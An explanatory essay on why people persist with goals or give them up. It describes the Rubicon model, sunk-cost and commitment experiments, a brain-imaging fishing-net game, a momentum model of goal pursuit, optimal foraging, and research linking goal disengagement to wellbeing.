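In 1987 the psychologists Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer divided the pursuit of a goal into phases. They named their model after the Rubicon, the river that Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, after which he could not avoid civil war. Someone who is thinking of learning Italian would go through it like this:

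1. **Weighing.** She compares Italian with other ways to spend her evenings, and asks how much she wants each and how likely she is to succeed.
2. **Committing.** She decides to learn Italian. This is the crossing of the Rubicon, and it turns a wish into an intention.
3. **Planning.** She works out when, where and how to learn, and finds a class on Tuesdays.
4. **Acting.** She goes to the class, and makes more effort when it gets difficult.

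In the full model, she later looks back and judges whether the result was worth it.

Heckhausen and Gollwitzer thought people's minds work differently before and after they make a decision. In one experiment, they interrupted people either before or after a choice between two tests and asked what they had been thinking about. Those who hadn't chosen yet thought more about the merits of the options, and those who had chosen thought more about how to carry out their choice.

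Planning in detail seems to help people reach their goals. Gollwitzer later studied plans of the form "if it is Tuesday at six, I will go straight from work to the class". In 2006 he and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that people who made such plans did better by about 0.65 standard deviations. This means the typical planner does better than about 74 per cent of people without a plan, though the true effect could be smaller if studies that found no benefit went unpublished.

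Taken literally, the Rubicon model implies that people are more stubborn than they are. If they stop comparing goals once they have committed to one, it is hard to see how they ever give it up. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2025), a review of why people persist, the neuroscientist Eleanor Holton and two colleagues, Niv and O'Reilly, call this the model's "glaring challenge".

### Attachment from choosing alone

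One familiar explanation of stubbornness is the sunk-cost effect, in which people carry on with something because of what they have already spent on it. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer arranged discounts for randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about 4.1 plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for those who had paid less, although going to more plays could not recover the money. The usual explanation is that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so they keep going to avoid feeling that they have wasted their money.

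People can become attached to a goal even before they start pursuing it. In 2022, Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz asked adults and children to choose between two goals to pursue later. Some learned what each goal would require of them before they chose, and others only afterwards. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly report that people who had already chosen tended to stay with their choice once they learned what it would require, although they had not yet put any time, money or effort into it.

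Suppose one goal takes ten minutes of work and another takes two. If most people who know this in advance pick the shorter one, but many who chose the longer one without knowing refuse to switch when they find out, then having chosen it must have made them more likely to keep it. They may have come to like the goal more because they chose it, as people do with snacks and holidays. They may also have wanted to seem consistent or to avoid deciding again.

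Shaozhe Cheng and colleagues (2023) looked for commitment in people's movements. Participants played a simple computer game in which they steered towards either of two equally good destinations. Sometimes the game unexpectedly pushed players off course, leaving them closer to the other destination. People often kept going towards their original destination, while a program that recalculated the best route after every step switched to the nearer one.

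Players who have already taken several steps might be trying not to waste them, so this result alone doesn't rule out sunk costs. But Cheng and colleagues also found that people avoided paths that kept both destinations available and preferred paths that committed them to one. Not wanting to waste past effort can't explain why people would give up options in advance, but Bratman's theory can, because keeping both open means having to decide again later.

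### The fishing-net experiment

These studies show that people stick to their goals, but not how they do so while remaining able to stop. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied this with a game in which people filled fishing nets. On each turn, a player saw how many octopuses, crabs and fish were on offer and chose one kind to add to her net. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched kinds lost everything in it. Each full net earned 25 pence, and a partly full one earned nothing.

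Suppose a net holds 40 creatures and the player has 24 octopuses. The game is offering 4 octopuses or 8 crabs a turn. If the offers stay the same, she needs four more turns to finish with octopuses and five to start again with crabs, so she should carry on. There are two ways in which it could become better to switch:

| What happens | Turns to finish with octopuses | Turns to fill the net with crabs |
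|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 5 |
| Octopuses fall from 4 to 2 a turn | 8 | 5 |
| Crabs rise from 8 to 14 a turn | 4 | 3 |

The researchers call the pressure to switch "frustration" when the player's own goal gets worse, and "temptation" when an alternative gets better. In the real game, offers drifted a little each turn and sometimes jumped, so playing well meant allowing for future changes. Thirty people played 300 turns in a brain scanner and another 100 outside it. A computer model that simulated possible futures and chose the creature likely to fill the net soonest predicted their choices better than simpler models did. But people stayed with their current creature longer than the model did, and this bias grew as the net filled. The model already accounted for a fuller net needing fewer turns, so being nearly finished doesn't fully explain people's extra persistence.

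Outside the scanner, the players also did a memory task before each turn. An octopus, a crab and a fish appeared at random places on the screen for half a second, and the players had to click where each had been. They knew the task wouldn't affect their fishing, but they were faster and more accurate at locating the creature they were collecting. The longer they had been collecting it, the more accurate they became. Players with a larger advantage for the creature they were collecting also tended to persist too long, with a correlation of 0.50.

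During a pursuit, people's memory for their own creature improved, while their memory for the other two did not get noticeably worse, so their attention narrowed in a relative sense. As the net filled, people became less likely to switch because their own creature had become scarce, and their tendency to switch because another had become plentiful fell even more. Late in a pursuit of octopuses, they were still fairly likely to react if octopuses became scarce, but much less likely to react if crabs became plentiful.

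This partly answers the problem with the Rubicon model. A person who has committed to a goal can stop comparing it with every alternative and still give it up, as long as she keeps checking how it is going.

In the brain scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked how full the net was, even between decisions. People whose vmPFC tracked their progress more strongly persisted more and had a larger memory advantage. Activity in part of the striatum, deeper in the brain, continued to reflect the value of the player's own creature but gradually stopped reflecting the value of the best alternative. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which was higher when switching was worthwhile, tracked the alternatives throughout.

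A scan can't show whether a brain area causes behaviour or only accompanies it, so Eleanor Holton and colleagues gave the fishing game to people with brain damage. They recruited 26 patients and analysed the results of the 23 who passed the comprehension questions and finished the task. The vmPFC was the only area where damage was linked to less persistence. The five patients with damage there filled a net in about 0.8 fewer turns than the other patients. They did no worse than healthy people of the same age, so they weren't switching at random.

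The study had only five patients, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance. Still, the patients' results agree with the scans, which came from different people. The patients' advantage depends on the game, which often rewards switching. Someone with the same damage might do badly at writing a novel.

### Three benefits of stubbornness

Holton, Niv and O'Reilly argue that behaviour that looks too stubborn in a short experiment can make sense over a lifetime. They suggest three benefits of such behaviour, and illustrate the first with the example of a person who decides in the morning to make lasagne for dinner.

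Once she has decided, she can ignore other recipes and think only about what she needs for this one. She avoids the mental effort of switching between plans, and if her housemate is buying the pasta, she doesn't waste his time. So a settled goal saves effort, as Bratman thought. This account differs from the sunk-cost explanation because the benefit begins as soon as she decides, before she has spent anything. It also predicts that people will overlook information about alternatives, which the sunk-cost explanation, based on fear of waste, doesn't. If the account is right, people should be more committed when they have many alternatives or when finding out about them is difficult.

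The second benefit is **protection from temptation**. People often prefer a larger reward that comes later until a smaller one is close. A common formula for this is

present value = reward ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

where *k* is a measure of impatience. Suppose *k* is 1 when the delay is in hours. The cook could have a takeaway worth 6 to her at six o'clock, or a lasagne worth 10 at eight. At noon, the takeaway is worth 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 and the lasagne 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11, so she prefers the lasagne. At six, as she walks past the takeaway, it is worth 6 and the lasagne only 10 ÷ 3 = 3.33. By eight o'clock she would wish that she had waited. If her goal makes her less likely to notice the takeaway, or to want it, it prevents this temporary reversal. The sunk-cost explanation is about what she has already spent, whereas this one is about her being a worse judge at six than she was at noon.

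This is close to Richard Holton's argument about Homer, but there is little direct evidence for it. The review cites an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognise a word for a temptation, such as "basketball". Like other priming results, this one needs to be repeated with larger samples.

The third benefit is **motivation**. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people may start a game for the exercise or the company, but once they are playing, they want to win. A player would struggle to decide where to kick a ball by asking what would be best for their friendships. Aiming to score makes the choice clearer, and getting closer to scoring is rewarding in itself. On this account, people persist because progress towards the goal has become attractive, not because they can't bear to lose what they have put in. A child, for example, can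 spend half an hour building a tower and then knock it over at once without seeming to mind losing it.

A goal that motivates someone in this way can keep motivating them after it stops serving its purpose. A man who plays football for his health may keep playing on an injured knee because his team is losing. The three benefits explain why stubbornness is generally useful, but they don't show that people are stubborn to the right degree. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly leave to future research the question of whether people adjust their commitment to the circumstances.

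### When to leave

Biologists have a simple rule for when an animal should stop what it is doing. The ecologist Eric Charnov showed in 1976 that an animal feeding on a dwindling patch of food should leave when its current rate of return falls below the long-run average for the whole area, including travel time.

Suppose a bird finds 12 berries in its first minute at a bush, then 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 in the following minutes. All the bushes are alike, and flying from one to another takes three minutes.

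| Minutes at each bush | Berries from each bush | Minutes including flight | Berries per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 22 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 30 | 6 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 40 | 8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 42 | 9 | 4.7 |

The bird does best if it leaves after four minutes. In the fourth minute it finds 6 berries, which is more than the average of 5.1, but in the fifth it would find only 4. If the flight took one minute instead of three, the best average would be 7.5 berries a minute and the bird should leave after three minutes. So it is rational to persist longer when changing takes more time or effort.

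To follow this rule, the bird needs to know only how much it is getting from its own bush and how much it usually gets elsewhere. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that people may monitor their goals in a similar way, by comparing their progress with a stored standard. That would explain why the fishing players reacted more to frustration than to temptation. It would also explain why people can miss a good opportunity, just as a bird that watches only its own bush can miss a much better one nearby.

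The rule works only if someone applies it. The review describes a decision task in which more apathetic people continued a sequence of actions for too long. Someone who stays in a dull job may therefore be failing to reconsider it rather than strongly committed to it.

### Momentum

The bird gets berries from a bush every minute, but many human goals bring a benefit only at the end. Half a bridge doesn't help anyone cross a river. A builder who decided whether to continue by comparing her current return with an average would leave every bridge unfinished, so she needs another way to measure her progress.

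Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, propose that people use a goal's momentum:

momentum = progress so far × current rate of progress

Progress is the fraction of the goal the person has completed. The term "momentum" comes from physics, where it means an object's mass times its velocity, so a heavy object is hard to stop even when moving slowly.

They tested the idea with a card game in which players collected sets of seven identical tokens (cats, hats or cars). On each turn, a player tried for one kind of token and had a certain chance of getting it. Every 30 turns, the chances changed and a different token became the easiest to get. Players earned points only for complete sets. Unlike the fishing players, they kept their tokens when they switched, so they could leave a set and come back to it.

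Suppose a player has five cats and one hat. Cats used to be common, but now she has a 20 per cent chance of getting a cat when she tries and an 80 per cent chance of getting a hat.

| Set | Progress | Rate | Momentum | Average turns to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 5/7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10 |
| Hats | 1/7 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 |

She would finish the hats sooner, but the cats have more momentum, so a player who followed momentum would keep trying for cats. Real players also have to learn the new chances from experience, so just after a change they may still think that cats are common, which gives the cat set even more momentum.

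Across four experiments, 199 people played versions of this game. They tended to choose the fullest set even when it wasn't the best one to pursue. They also tended to go back to it after leaving it, so they weren't merely reluctant to switch. In the first experiment, they did only slightly better than a program that always preferred the fullest set, and in the second, no better. In the third, the researchers told people the chances at each stage, though not which token was now the easiest to get. This helped, but people still favoured the fullest set too much.

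Aenugu and O'Doherty then compared mathematical models of how people chose. The momentum model, which learned the rate from experience, fitted people's choices better than one that estimated how soon they would finish each set. All the models allowed for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, so momentum explained something beyond habit or the difficulty of switching. In the fourth experiment, a set of cats needed four tokens, hats six and cars eight. A player with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens to finish either set, but she has half the cats and three-quarters of the cars. The model that used these fractions again fitted best.

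Sunk costs also don't easily explain the results, because a player who switched from cats to hats kept all her cats. She might still have felt that her earlier turns would be wasted if she never finished the set. When people knew the chances, the momentum model described 42 per cent of them less well than a simpler strategy, which was to find the easiest token and stick with it. These players collected more sets than the others.

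Following momentum takes less calculation than careful forecasting because the player doesn't have to simulate the future. In simulations, it did almost as well as forecasting when the chances drifted gradually, but fell behind when they reversed suddenly. This agrees with Kinny and Georgeff's results for bold robots. Since the game was full of sudden changes, it probably made people look more foolish than they would in a world that changed more gradually.

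### Giving up and wellbeing

People sometimes find that a goal, such as keeping a job or a marriage, has become impossible. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues argue that two abilities protect people from distress when this happens. *Disengagement* means withdrawing both effort and commitment from the old goal. A man who stops training after an injury but still thinks of himself as a future champion has withdrawn only his effort. *Reengagement* means finding a new goal. Researchers usually measure the two abilities by asking people how easy they generally find it to let goals go or take up new ones.

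In 2020 Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath combined studies of how well people let goals go (disengagement) and find new ones (reengagement). *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) gives their main results, from 7,241 people. Wellbeing had small correlations with both, 0.08 for disengagement and 0.19 for reengagement. If the measures follow bell curves, someone better than average at letting goals go has about a 53 per cent chance of above-average wellbeing, and someone better than average at finding new goals has about a 56 per cent chance.

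Barlow and colleagues found the opposite pattern in people at risk of depression. Those who gave up goals more easily had more depressive symptoms. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly suggest that depression may itself make people give up too many goals. For example, a person might stop seeing friends, applying for jobs and cooking proper meals, even though none of these goals is impossible.

Wrosch and Miller (2009), in *Depressive Symptoms Can Be Useful*, proposed that low mood might help people give up unattainable goals and so feel better later. They followed adolescent girls for about 19 months and reported that girls with more depressive symptoms at the start became readier to give up goals, and that those who became readier had fewer symptoms later. If low mood leads people to give up goals, the two could appear together in a study that measures both at one time, even if giving up goals helps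 in the long run.

The benefit probably also depends on whether the goal is actually blocked. *Long-term effects of goal disturbance and adjustment on well-being in cancer patients* (2015) reports that patients whose illness had disrupted their goals had a lower quality of life during treatment. But among patients who found it easy to let goals go, the same increase in disruption went with only about half the drop in quality of life. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* (2024), which concerns people's general tendencies, reports that those who disengaged more readily had lower self-esteem and less confidence in their abilities. Being able to drop an impossible goal may be useful, even if it is bad to drop goals whenever they get difficult.

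Riddell and colleagues combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals and rated the overall evidence as low to moderate in quality. Many of the studies measured everything at once, so they can't show which came first. The results also varied widely, and journals may not have published weak results. Levitt's coin-toss study is better evidence about cause and effect, but its participants were already undecided, and many of the goals they considered giving up were still achievable.

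### Goals that last for years

The experiments that measure persistence most precisely use goals that least resemble the ones people care about most. In the fishing game, players filled a net in about seven turns on average, and the whole visit took up to three hours. The card game lasted about half an hour. Nobody in either game had to keep pursuing a goal through an illness, a move to another city or the birth of a child.

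Short games may also mislead us about how people stop pursuing goals. In her thesis, *Building agency*, Aenugu (2027) observes that people constantly interrupt long-term goals but rarely abandon them altogether. A novelist may leave her book for a year and still intend to finish it. Players could return to a set in the card game, but leaving a net in the fishing game meant losing it. Neither game shows how a pause gradually becomes an abandonment, or whether people notice when it does.

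Players' values also stayed fixed, because the researchers paid the same rate for each full net or set throughout. The bird's rule assumes that a berry is worth as much in the fifth minute as in the first. A medical student, by contrast, may be making excellent progress when she realises, after six years, that she no longer wants to be a doctor. She isn't frustrated, since the goal is as achievable as ever, and she may not be tempted by another career. She now values the goal less, and neither momentum nor a comparison with her average progress would lead her to stop.

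Such a change can also be hard to tell from temptation. When Homer lies in bed wondering whether he wants to be a morning runner, he may have realized that he doesn't, or he may only be sleepy. Richard Holton's argument suggests that he should get up and run, then ask himself again in the afternoon. If he still doesn't want to be a runner when he is wide awake and his next run is days away, he has a much better reason to give up the goal.
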